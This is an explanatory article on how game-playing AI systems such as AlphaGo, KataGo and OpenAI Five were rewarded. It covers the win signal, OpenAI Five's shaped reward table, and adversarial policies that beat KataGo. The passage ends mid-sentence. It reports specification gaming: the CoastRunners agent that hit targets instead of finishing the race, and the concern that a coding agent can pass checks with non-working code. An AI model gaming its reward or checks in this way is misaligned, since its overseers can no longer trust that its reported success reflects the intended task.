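# Win Signals and Shaped Rewards in Game-Playing AI: AlphaGo, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Atari Agents

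## What is the clean-objective explanation of game AI success?

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the 1950s, and between 2013 and 2019 learning programs matched or nearly matched the best human players in several of them. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Specialists had thought this was at least ten years away, Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* (2020). In April 2019 OpenAI Five defeated the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and that same year DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league of StarCraft II.

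The clean-objective explanation is a common account of why game AI succeeds. The rules of a game define who wins, so a program that learns to win has learned exactly what its designers wanted. This explanation is plausible for Go and chess, but it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these programs learned at least partly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step the program, called the agent, observes its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and a reward function, a rule that the designers choose, assigns a number to what happened. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability based on what the agent has observed. In OpenAI Five the policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters, which are adjusted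 during training.

The usual formal frame is the Markov decision process, which *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), a paper on a Go program called QZero, sets out. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of passing from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent learns to make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

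Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, which has a large effect in long games. With γ = 0.99, a win 150 steps away counts for about 22% of its full value, and a win 20,000 steps away counts for less than 10⁻⁸⁷ of it. With γ = 0.9999, the win 20,000 steps away keeps about 14% of its value.

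The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. If a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and there is no discounting, a value of 0.4 for a Go position means an expected win rate of 70% from there.

An agent that loses a game gets the same −1 for its good moves as for its bad ones. Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the game gets longer. Playing a very large number of games helps, and self-play provides the opponents by having the agent play copies or earlier versions of itself. This suits zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because every game gives a usable result for both sides.

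Designers also decide how often the agent receives reward. In Go, the reward is sparse if the agent receives only +1 or −1 at the end of the game. A shaped reward adds terms for events along the way, such as each monster killed in Dota 2 (Irpan, 2018). A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what they want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI used the score as a proxy for finishing the race quickly. But the score came from hitting targets along the route, and the agent learned to hit targets instead of finishing. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

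### The four games

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves, with around 250 legal choices at each, and both players can see the whole board.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a 45-minute game takes OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps, compared with 150 moves for a game of Go and 80 for chess.

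StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players, usually two, gather resources, build bases and command armies until one side loses its buildings or concedes. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, a Google DeepMind retrospective, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) single out the game's real-time play and imperfect information as the difficulties AlphaStar had to handle.

The Atari benchmark is a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network learned to play 49 of them from the pixels on the screen. The agent's reward comes from the game's score, and many of the games have no opponent to beat.

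### The explanation and its holders

In its strongest form, the clean-objective explanation starts from the premise that reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward. In most tasks, people can write down only an approximation of what they want, and the harder an agent optimises that approximation, the more it exploits the errors in it. On this account, the reward for winning at Go or chess has no such errors, so designers could add computing power and self-play for as long as they liked, and every gain in reward was a gain in playing strength.

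In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) argues that a chess player who wants only to win values the queen only as a means of winning, so the designer can write down the whole objective: 1 for each winning state, −1 for each losing state, and 0 for every other state. He argues that writing down the objective is difficult and perhaps impossible in more complex domains, and that small mistakes can be ruinous.

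Van Roy's example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. A distant goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it requires passing through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and after each visit to the goal the agent returns to the common state for a long while. The best policy is to keep making the trip. A designer might add a small reward at the stepping stone, say M/20, because it leads somewhere good. If trips are slow enough and M is large enough, the agent then maximizes the designer's reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. It receives M/20 per step under the designer's reward but −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst average possible. Van Roy cites a theorem that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the same result once the goal is valuable and rare enough.

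This result is the best reason to think that an exact reward matters. It proves that a small error in the reward can ruin a policy, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because it is a worst case in an environment chosen to produce the failure. Shaped rewards in games routinely reward means to winning, and whether this ruins policies there is an empirical question.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave a version of this explanation in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), where he listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Moufarek and Bolton make a stronger claim, that DeepMind's earlier work demonstrated that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough ...", while the real world has no scores or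 rule books. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws the same contrast between games, which have a score or a clear winner, and real tasks, which have no reward function.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei extends the idea beyond games. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to build a reinforcement learning environment.

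Dota 2 complicates that equivalence. It has as definite a winner as Go, but Berner and colleagues ran their training games at about half real-time speed, so a 45-minute match took roughly an hour and a half to produce a result. Dota 2 is therefore a poor candidate by Wei's second condition, and a designer who wants frequent feedback has to reward something other than the result.

### Three claims in one

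The first claim is that the agent's training reward is exactly the designers' goal, not a proxy for it. This can mean that the win signal is enough for top play, or that no other reward would work. An agent that stalls when it receives only the win signal would be evidence against the first reading. A champion trained on a different reward would be evidence against the second, and OpenAI Five looks like such a champion. Berner and colleagues state their goal as maximising the probability of beating professional players, but write that "In practice, we maximize a reward function which includes additional signals", among them characters dying and the collection of resources. They report that these signals were important for successful training.

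Exact evaluation means that researchers can check easily and without error whether an agent reached its goal, whatever signal it learned from. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the 2025 announcement of Kaggle Game Arena, says that games are good tests of AI partly because they give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success". It adds that games require planning and adaptation, that they get harder as opponents improve, and that researchers can inspect a model's reasoning as it plays. The contestants are general-purpose language models, not specialised game programs, and they play chess far worse than AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go. Their chess results can be checked just as exactly as AlphaZero's, so exact evaluation cannot by itself explain mastery, although it helps researchers see which changes work.

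Game results that mislead about strength would count against exact evaluation. A single result is beyond dispute, but "plays better than people" is a generalisation from many results against particular opponents. When OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The human side abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it lost, but excluding those games only lowers the win rate to about 99.0%. The problem is more serious when agents have played only each other. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing each other, and each did well against the opponent it had trained with. When the researchers matched one with an opponent from another training run that differed only in its random seed, performance collapsed.

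The third claim is that the game is closed, meaning that the agent can only get reward by playing the game as intended. A game can have an exact reward and still not be closed. For example, a chess program that receives +1 for a win might find a way to crash its opponent's software, so that the opponent forfeits. The reward function would still be the one Van Roy wrote down, but the program would not have won by playing chess. One confirmed case of this kind would show that a win condition does not guarantee closure. Showing that success does not require closure would take stronger evidence, namely an agent that could have gained reward from an exploit within its reach but became a strong player anyway.

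Irpan combines the first and third claims in one phrase, "a learnable, ungameable reward", and gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss as his example. In AI safety discussions, the argument often rests mainly on the third. On this view, AlphaZero's designers could push optimisation as far as they did because reward hacking was hardly possible in chess, whereas a programming agent can learn to pass a check with code that does not work. If that is right, success in games is weak evidence about what the same methods will do in open settings.

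### Rival explanations

Go and chess have other features that help AI, and any of them might explain its success. One is that they can be simulated perfectly. The rules of Go fit in a few lines of code, and a computer can play the game millions of times without acting in the physical world. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy lists three requirements for an environment in which an AI can practise, only the last of which concerns the objective: it can be reset, many attempts are practical, and an automatic process can reward each attempt.

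The simulator also makes it easy to search ahead. Before each move, AlphaGo ran Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* points out that this requires a model of how the game responds to each move, which the paper's own agent, QZero, does without. Search also eases credit assignment. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, on rebuilding AlphaGo, compares this with language models, where simple reinforcement learning has to find out which of more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) led to the right answer. AlphaGo's search instead suggests a better action at every move. On this account, the win signal was workable because search turned it into 150 training targets per game, one for each move. In Dota 2, where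 OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, the same kind of search would take far more computation.

Game length and full information are other candidate explanations. "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not," writes Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explaining why the platform added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf. Irpan also says learning is easier with near-unlimited experience, self-play, a simplified version of the problem and, where designers must shape the reward, shaping that is rich and quick. OpenAI Five had some of this help, since it played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and hand-written scripts decided the order in which its heroes bought items.

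We cannot use Go and chess to decide between these accounts, because both have a definite winner, short games, a fully visible board and a fast simulator. Dota 2 and StarCraft II also have a definite winner but lack most of the other features. Atari games have a fast simulator but a score instead of a winner. If the clean objective was the main reason for success, the win signal alone should be enough to train a successful agent in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, given enough computing power. If the other features mattered more, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar should have needed something besides the win signal to start learning.

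## How far did the win signal alone carry AlphaGo and its successors?

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began its training by imitating human experts, so it did not learn from wins alone. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games, learned only from the results of their own games, and became stronger. Board games are therefore the best evidence for the clean-objective explanation. The explanation needs qualifying even there, because programs of this kind play carelessly when they are far ahead, and some of the strongest lose to an attacker that human amateurs can beat.

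### AlphaGo began with human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes a program with two kinds of neural network. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position.

AlphaGo's training started with imitation learning. Its policy network learned to predict the expert's next move in positions from games between human experts. Winning played no part at this stage, because the network was trained to match the expert's move.

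The next stage, self-play, was the first to use the win signal. The signal shifted the policy network's probabilities towards moves that occurred in won games, but the network had already learned human openings and tactics.

The value network then learned from the self-play games to predict the winner from a position partway through. The policy network chose the moves in those games without any search, so the games took little compute to produce. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that they were still good enough to train a decent value network.

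During a match, Monte Carlo tree search combined the two networks. The policy network directed the search to plausible moves, and the value network evaluated the position at the end of each line of play, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

AlphaGo learned from human games first, so it skipped the stage of random play, when the result of a game carries very little information about good Go. Its victory over Lee Sedol therefore can't show how much the win signal contributed.

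### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero for DeepMind, they gave a practical reason for removing human games from its training: for some problems, human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion.

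AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and DeepMind later took it to Atari games as well with MuZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the training in one formula. A single network with parameters θ takes a position and produces a vector of move probabilities **p** and a value v. When a game ends, the rules give the outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position in the game, training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

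l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value prediction. It is 0 if the network predicted the result exactly and 4 if it predicted a certain win for the side that lost.

The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** compares the network's move probabilities, **p**, with **π**, the probabilities that the tree search produced for the same position based on how often it tried each move. The term is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so the network learns to favor the same moves as the search without looking ahead.

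The term c‖θ‖², which is not specific to Go or chess, penalises large parameters to discourage the network from overfitting to recent games.

Of the two training targets, only the game result z comes directly from the rules. But the search that produces the other target, the move probabilities **π**, relies on the value estimate v, which is trained to predict z, so **π** also depends on game results.

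### From one result to a target for every move

The network might rate a Go position at move 20 as even, giving Black a value v of 0. If Black wins 130 moves later, the result z is 1 and the squared error is 1. Training that moves v by 2% of the distance to z would raise it to 0.02. If Black then lost the next game from the same position, v would fall back to almost exactly 0.

A single result is therefore very weak evidence of an early position's value, but the noise averages out over many games. If Black wins 70% of games from a position, v settles near 0.4, because the average result is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. The same position seldom recurs after the opening, but the network uses the same parameters for all positions, so an adjustment for one also changes the values of similar ones.

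The search then turns these values into advice about moves. Wu gives the selection rule for KataGo, his open-source Go program, which follows AlphaZero's design. At each position the search tries the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value found after the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move. The second part favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has hardly examined.

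Suppose there are two moves, A with P = 0.6 and B with P = 0.4. If both lead to equally good positions, 100 tries split about 60 to 40 and the network learns nothing new. But if the network has learned from earlier games to value the positions after B at 0.3 and those after A at −0.1, the tries split about 14 to 86. Training then pushes the network's probability for B from 0.40 towards 0.86, even though nobody has won the current game yet. In the next round, the search starts from better probabilities, so the self-play is stronger and its results are a better guide to good play.

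Credit assignment still takes a lot of computation. Wu points out that the value prediction has "only one noisy binary result per entire game" to learn from. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, to generate AlphaZero's games and another 64 to train the network. Wu estimates that the main Go run took about 41 TPU-years.

The win signal was enough for AlphaZero to reach top play in chess, shogi and Go, given search, a perfect simulator and a great deal of computing power. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

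Stockfish is evidence against the stronger reading, on which no other objective would work. The version that AlphaZero played judged positions by adding up features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. These are means to winning, like the queen in Van Roy's example. Deep Blue, which had a very similar design, defeated the human world champion in 1997. Search makes up for many errors in such an evaluation, because it can check whether the opponent's replies undo a gain in material. The parallel is loose because Stockfish's evaluation isn't a training reward, but it shows that a program can play chess above human level while judging positions by proxies. AlphaZero's superiority doesn't isolate the benefit of an exact objective, since AlphaZero also had a neural network, a different search and different hardware.

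### Slack moves

In Go, the reward z is +1 for a win, whether by half a point or by fifty, and −1 for a loss. Suppose a program is ahead and has two moves to choose from. One keeps a 30-point lead and wins 99.0% of the time. The other gives up 20 points to make the program's last weak group safe, and wins 99.5% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.99, so under this reward the program is right to give up the points, though a human player might call the move slack.

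If several moves win almost every time, the true differences between their values can be smaller than the network's errors, so the choice among them is close to arbitrary. The same thing happens in a lost position, where every move has a value near −1 and a reckless attempt that loses by 80 points gets the same reward as a sound defence that loses by one.

Chess has no margin of victory, but a win can come sooner or later, and z is the same either way. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on a chess programming forum, Brausch described the effect in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. He wrote that the program outplayed Stockfish in the middlegame, but in won endgames it gave away pieces for nothing until the 50-move rule came close, and only then played properly and won. That rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or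 a pawn move.

Other contributors to *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* disagreed about the cause. One said that finding any winning line is very different from finding the shortest. Another suspected the tree search, because a version of the chess program Komodo with the same kind of search also took longer than necessary to win. These are users' impressions, not measurements, but they fit the reward well, which doesn't penalize delay until it threatens to turn the win into a draw.

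*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) reports that Leela's developers added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The value alone does not distinguish a shorter winning line from a longer one, but a search with this prediction can choose the shorter line.

KataGo's remedy was to change the objective. Wu wanted the program to be useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. Someone who reviews a game wants to know which move is worth more points even after the winner is clear. And a program that gives a large handicap starts from a position where almost everything looks lost. KataGo's search therefore maximises the expected value of

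sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

In this formula, π is the constant 3.14…, x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The first part is the win signal, +1 or −1. The rest rewards a margin larger than x₀, with diminishing returns for very large gains. In the main training run, the weight c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that.

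This changes which moves are best. Suppose KataGo's expected winning margin on a full-sized board is 10 points, and a riskier move could win by 20. With c = 0.4, the extra 10 points add about 0.12 to the total, while a narrow loss lowers it from 1 to about −1.13. The riskier move is therefore better if its risk of losing is below about 5%. Under a pure win reward, no number of points would justify any extra risk.

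KataGo's training rewarded more than winning. It still became superhuman and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero for Go, with about one fiftieth of the computation. So even in Go, strong play doesn't depend on rewarding only the win.

Wu attributes much of that efficiency to general improvements in training and network design, and some to having KataGo's network also predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. The score term was not the main reason. It is part of the reward, whereas the two predictions are additional training targets. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone shows only that something was wrong with its assessment, while the ownership target shows where. The win signal was sufficient in principle, but these more detailed targets sped up learning. In Wu's two-day comparison runs, removing both lowered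 the program's rating from 1329 to 1139 Elo, and the full version had reached that lower level in about 60% of the training time.

People now use KataGo's ownership prediction to study games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to map the territory at move 75 of the second game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo. The paper compares this map with one from another program, Leela Zero, to check that the map isn't an artefact of KataGo's network.

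Slack play is consistent with a reward for winning, so whether it is a fault in the objective depends on what the designers want. It does not hurt a team that wants to win matches, but a teacher, or a spectator who wants to see a lead defended properly, wants something that the win condition leaves out.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exposed a different kind of failure in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs solely to beat KataGo. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

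A new adversary loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. They produced two attacks that work in quite different ways.

An adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9% of games. It exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the large areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too and won on the count.

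The scoring rules explain the result. Human players agree which stones are dead at the end of the game and remove them, and by that method KataGo would have won easily. Computer Go commonly uses Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board automatically as it stands. Under these rules, a player gets no points for an empty area that also touches enemy stones, even dead ones, so KataGo needed to capture those stones before passing.

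Wang and colleagues reject some observers' suspicion that KataGo was following human conventions and had lost on a technicality. They had switched off all of KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and KataGo had trained on the scoring rules they used, among others. It also receives the rules in force as an input.

KataGo's learning was at fault, because it lost under the same scoring rules it had trained with. But the attack also exposes a gap in the objective. Human players agree on which stones are dead, and programmers replaced that agreement with a mechanical count so that a computer could score millions of games without a referee. The count is exact, but in unfinished positions like these, the adversary was rewarded for wins that no human player would recognise.

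Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The passing attack then lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule also made KataGo lose stones in certain standoffs where whoever moves first loses them and the right move is to pass.

They trained a new adversary against the patched program, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched version when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Against the original version, it won 97.3%. Even with 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

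Here the ring really is captured, so KataGo loses under any scoring rules. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

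The fault here lies entirely with the learning. An agent that lost a ring of stones, and the game with it, correctly received a reward of −1. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to v = 0.98, so losing after that prediction would produce a squared error of 3.92 under AlphaZero's formula, almost the maximum of 4. Training on this signal would have corrected the mistake if self-play had produced such positions often enough.

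KataGo's score term probably doesn't explain its vulnerability to the cyclic attack. The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have also used the attack successfully on both programs. Wu describes most other self-taught Go programs as having no score term.

### What self-play leaves unlearned

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This matters for the clean-objective explanation because the adversary also learned from the result of the game, a signal as exact as KataGo's, and became a very weak Go player. The objective of winning is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the opponents.

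In self-play, one copy of the program wins when the other loses, so their average reward is zero however well they play, and a weakness that neither copy exploits never causes a loss. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play still converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The win signal may therefore be enough to produce such a strategy in theory, but KataGo had not reached one after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training.

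The attacks also weaken the case for exact evaluation. KataGo's rating came from a very large number of games with undisputed results, but it measured strength against the opponents that KataGo had faced. Professionals and amateurs had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack already under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

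Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two other defences. The table shows how often some of the attacks won. "Positions" is the number of positions the defending program searched per move. Tseng and colleagues judged KataGo to be superhuman from 64 positions upwards.

| Defending program | Attack | Positions | Attacker's win rate | Source |
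|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
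| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer network | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, and giving away the stones would not have helped it even if the recapture had been legal. This is again a failure of learning, since the program had access to both the objective and the rules.

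Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the great majority of games. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against deep search, with about a quarter of the defender's computing power. A separately trained adversary, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defence therefore helped mainly by increasing the computation needed to attack a program that searches deeply. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

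KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, one that fails on large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but the cyclic attack beat it too.

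Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it gets little practice at finding them. They consider training against a varied population more promising, and cite AlphaStar, whose league included agents that trained only to exploit the others. They leave that approach to future work, along with methods from poker and Stratego that aim directly at an unexploitable strategy.

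## What exactly was OpenAI Five rewarded for?

OpenAI Five learned from a reward with 21 entries, only one of which was for winning the game. The rest covered things players watch to judge how a game is going, such as gold, kills and towers. So the first claim in the clean-objective explanation, that the training reward is exactly the designers' goal, is false for OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions. How much its reward differed from one for winning alone depends on the size of the entries and on three adjustments OpenAI made to them.

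In August 2017, OpenAI showed an earlier program that played Dota 2 one against one. Irpan (2017), an outside observer, assumed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that its reward was shaped, because using only wins and losses "would be insane". Four days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) confirmed that the program had received reward for winning and for "basic metrics like health and last hits".

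Berner and colleagues wrote OpenAI Five's reward at the start of the project, using team members' knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, which provably preserves the best policies in simpler settings, but they note that the proof does not cover their version. When announcing the program in June 2018, OpenAI (2018) also mentioned a bug that had heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25.

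### The reward table

Heroes earn gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises their level. They get much of both by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the computer-controlled units that march along three lanes towards each base. Towers defend the lanes, and the barracks and the ancient stand in each base.

The table lists every entry in the final reward beside its value in the version OpenAI published in 2018. All five heroes receive each team reward in full, while a solo reward goes only to the hero who earned it. The building entries are rewards for destroying an enemy building.

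| Kind | Event | Final reward | Goes to | 2018 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Winning the game | 5 | Team | 2.5 |
| Winning | Enemy ancient destroyed | 5 | Team | 7.5 |
| Buildings | Tier 1 tower | 2.25 | Team | 2.25 |
| Buildings | Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team | 3 |
| Buildings | Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team | 4.5 |
| Buildings | Tier 4 tower | 2.25 | Team | 2.25 |
| Buildings | Shrine | 2.25 | Team | 2.25 |
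| Buildings | Barracks | 6 | Team | 6 |
| Buildings | Bonus for the last enemy barracks | 4 | Team | 4 |
| Resources | 1,000 gold gained | 6 | Solo | 6 |
| Resources | 1,000 gold spent without using the courier | 0.6 | Solo | none |
| Resources | 1,000 experience points gained | 2 | Solo | 2 |
| Resources | Last hit (killing an enemy creep) | −0.16 | Solo | 0.16 |
| Resources | Deny (killing a creep on one's own side) | 0.15 | Solo | 0.2 |
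| Resources | Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team | none |
| Fighting | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo | −0.6 |
| Fighting | Dying | −1 | Solo | −1 |
| Fighting | Losing the courier | −2 | Team | none |
| Health | Going from no health to full health | 2 | Solo | 2 |
| Health | Going from no mana to full mana | 0.75 | Solo | 0.75 |
| Lanes | Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo | −0.02 (see below) |

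Killing an enemy hero still earns a net reward despite the penalty, because the kill brings gold and experience. Suppose a level-10 hero with 5,500 experience points dies to a single opponent. The formula in Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points* gives the killer 100 + 0.13 × 5,500 = 815 experience points, worth 1.63 in reward. A guide on the esports site bo3.gg puts the gold at 125 + 8 × 10 = 205, worth another 1.23. The kill is therefore worth 2.86 without the penalty and 2.26 with it, a reduction of about a fifth. Dota 2's developer changes these bounties from time to time, so the amounts in 2019 may have differed.

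The deduction for a last hit has the same purpose. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for killing a creep at about 0.4 after the deduction. A deny, which stops the other team from getting the last hit, has its own small reward.

Heroes keep the reward for gold after they spend or lose the gold. Health is different, because a hero that loses health also loses reward, and the loss grows as the hero gets closer to death. At a fraction x of full health, the hero's score is

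x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴

The health score is 2 at full health, about 1.44 at half health and 0 at death. Losing the first half of a hero's health therefore lowers the score by 0.56, losing the second half lowers it by 1.44, and dying subtracts a further 1 from the reward. OpenAI set this curve once and never tuned it.

Berner and colleagues randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes in training games and penalised it for leaving them, regardless of how well it was playing. They added this lane penalty because their agents had begun to move as a group of five in a single lane, fighting whoever came their way. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. When they later compared training with and without the assignments, the difference was small, and they concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary.

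### What changed after 2018

Most of the differences between the two versions are only in presentation. In 2018 a standing building was worth a weight multiplied by the sum of 1 and twice its remaining fraction of health. A tier 1 tower, with a weight of 0.75, was worth 2.25 at full health and 0.75 just before it fell. In the final version the attackers earned two-thirds of the reward as the building lost health and one-third when it fell, which is the same split. Destroying the ancient, which wins the game, was worth 10 in both versions before any adjustment. The lane penalty probably stayed the same too, since OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second and 0.02 per step equals 0.15 per second.

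Some of the new entries follow changes in the game OpenAI Five was playing. In June 2018 it played without Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that drops the Aegis, an item that revives the hero carrying it. A reward for the Aegis made sense only once Roshan was in the game. OpenAI Five's early matches also allowed each team several couriers, units that carry items from the shop to the heroes. From August 2018 it trained with one, so losing it became more serious.

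The reward for a last hit changed from positive to negative. If creeps gave the same gold and experience in both versions, the total reward for killing one fell from about 0.72 to 0.4. This was a large cut to one of the most frequent rewards in the game, but the basic design stayed the same.

### From the table to the hero's reward

The amounts in the table are raw. OpenAI first scaled them by how long the game had been running. Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, and late in the game one of them can kill many creeps with a single stroke. Without a correction, most of the reward would come from the end of the game and the agent would neglect the opening. OpenAI therefore multiplied each raw reward ρ, except the reward for winning, by a factor that shrinks with the game time T:

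ρ ← ρ × 0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

The factor that scales the rewards falls to 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.22 after 30 and 0.10 after 45. In the 2018 description it applied to every reward, including the one for winning, so a victory at minute 45 would have earned only 1.0 of the nominal 10. With the win reward exempt, the same victory earns about 5.5, with the full 5 for the win and 0.5 for destroying the ancient. This exemption may be the most important difference between the two versions, because it stops the reward for winning from shrinking in long games.

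OpenAI then shared rewards within the team. A parameter τ, called team spirit, sets how much of a hero's reward comes from its own actions and how much from the team's average, ρ̄:

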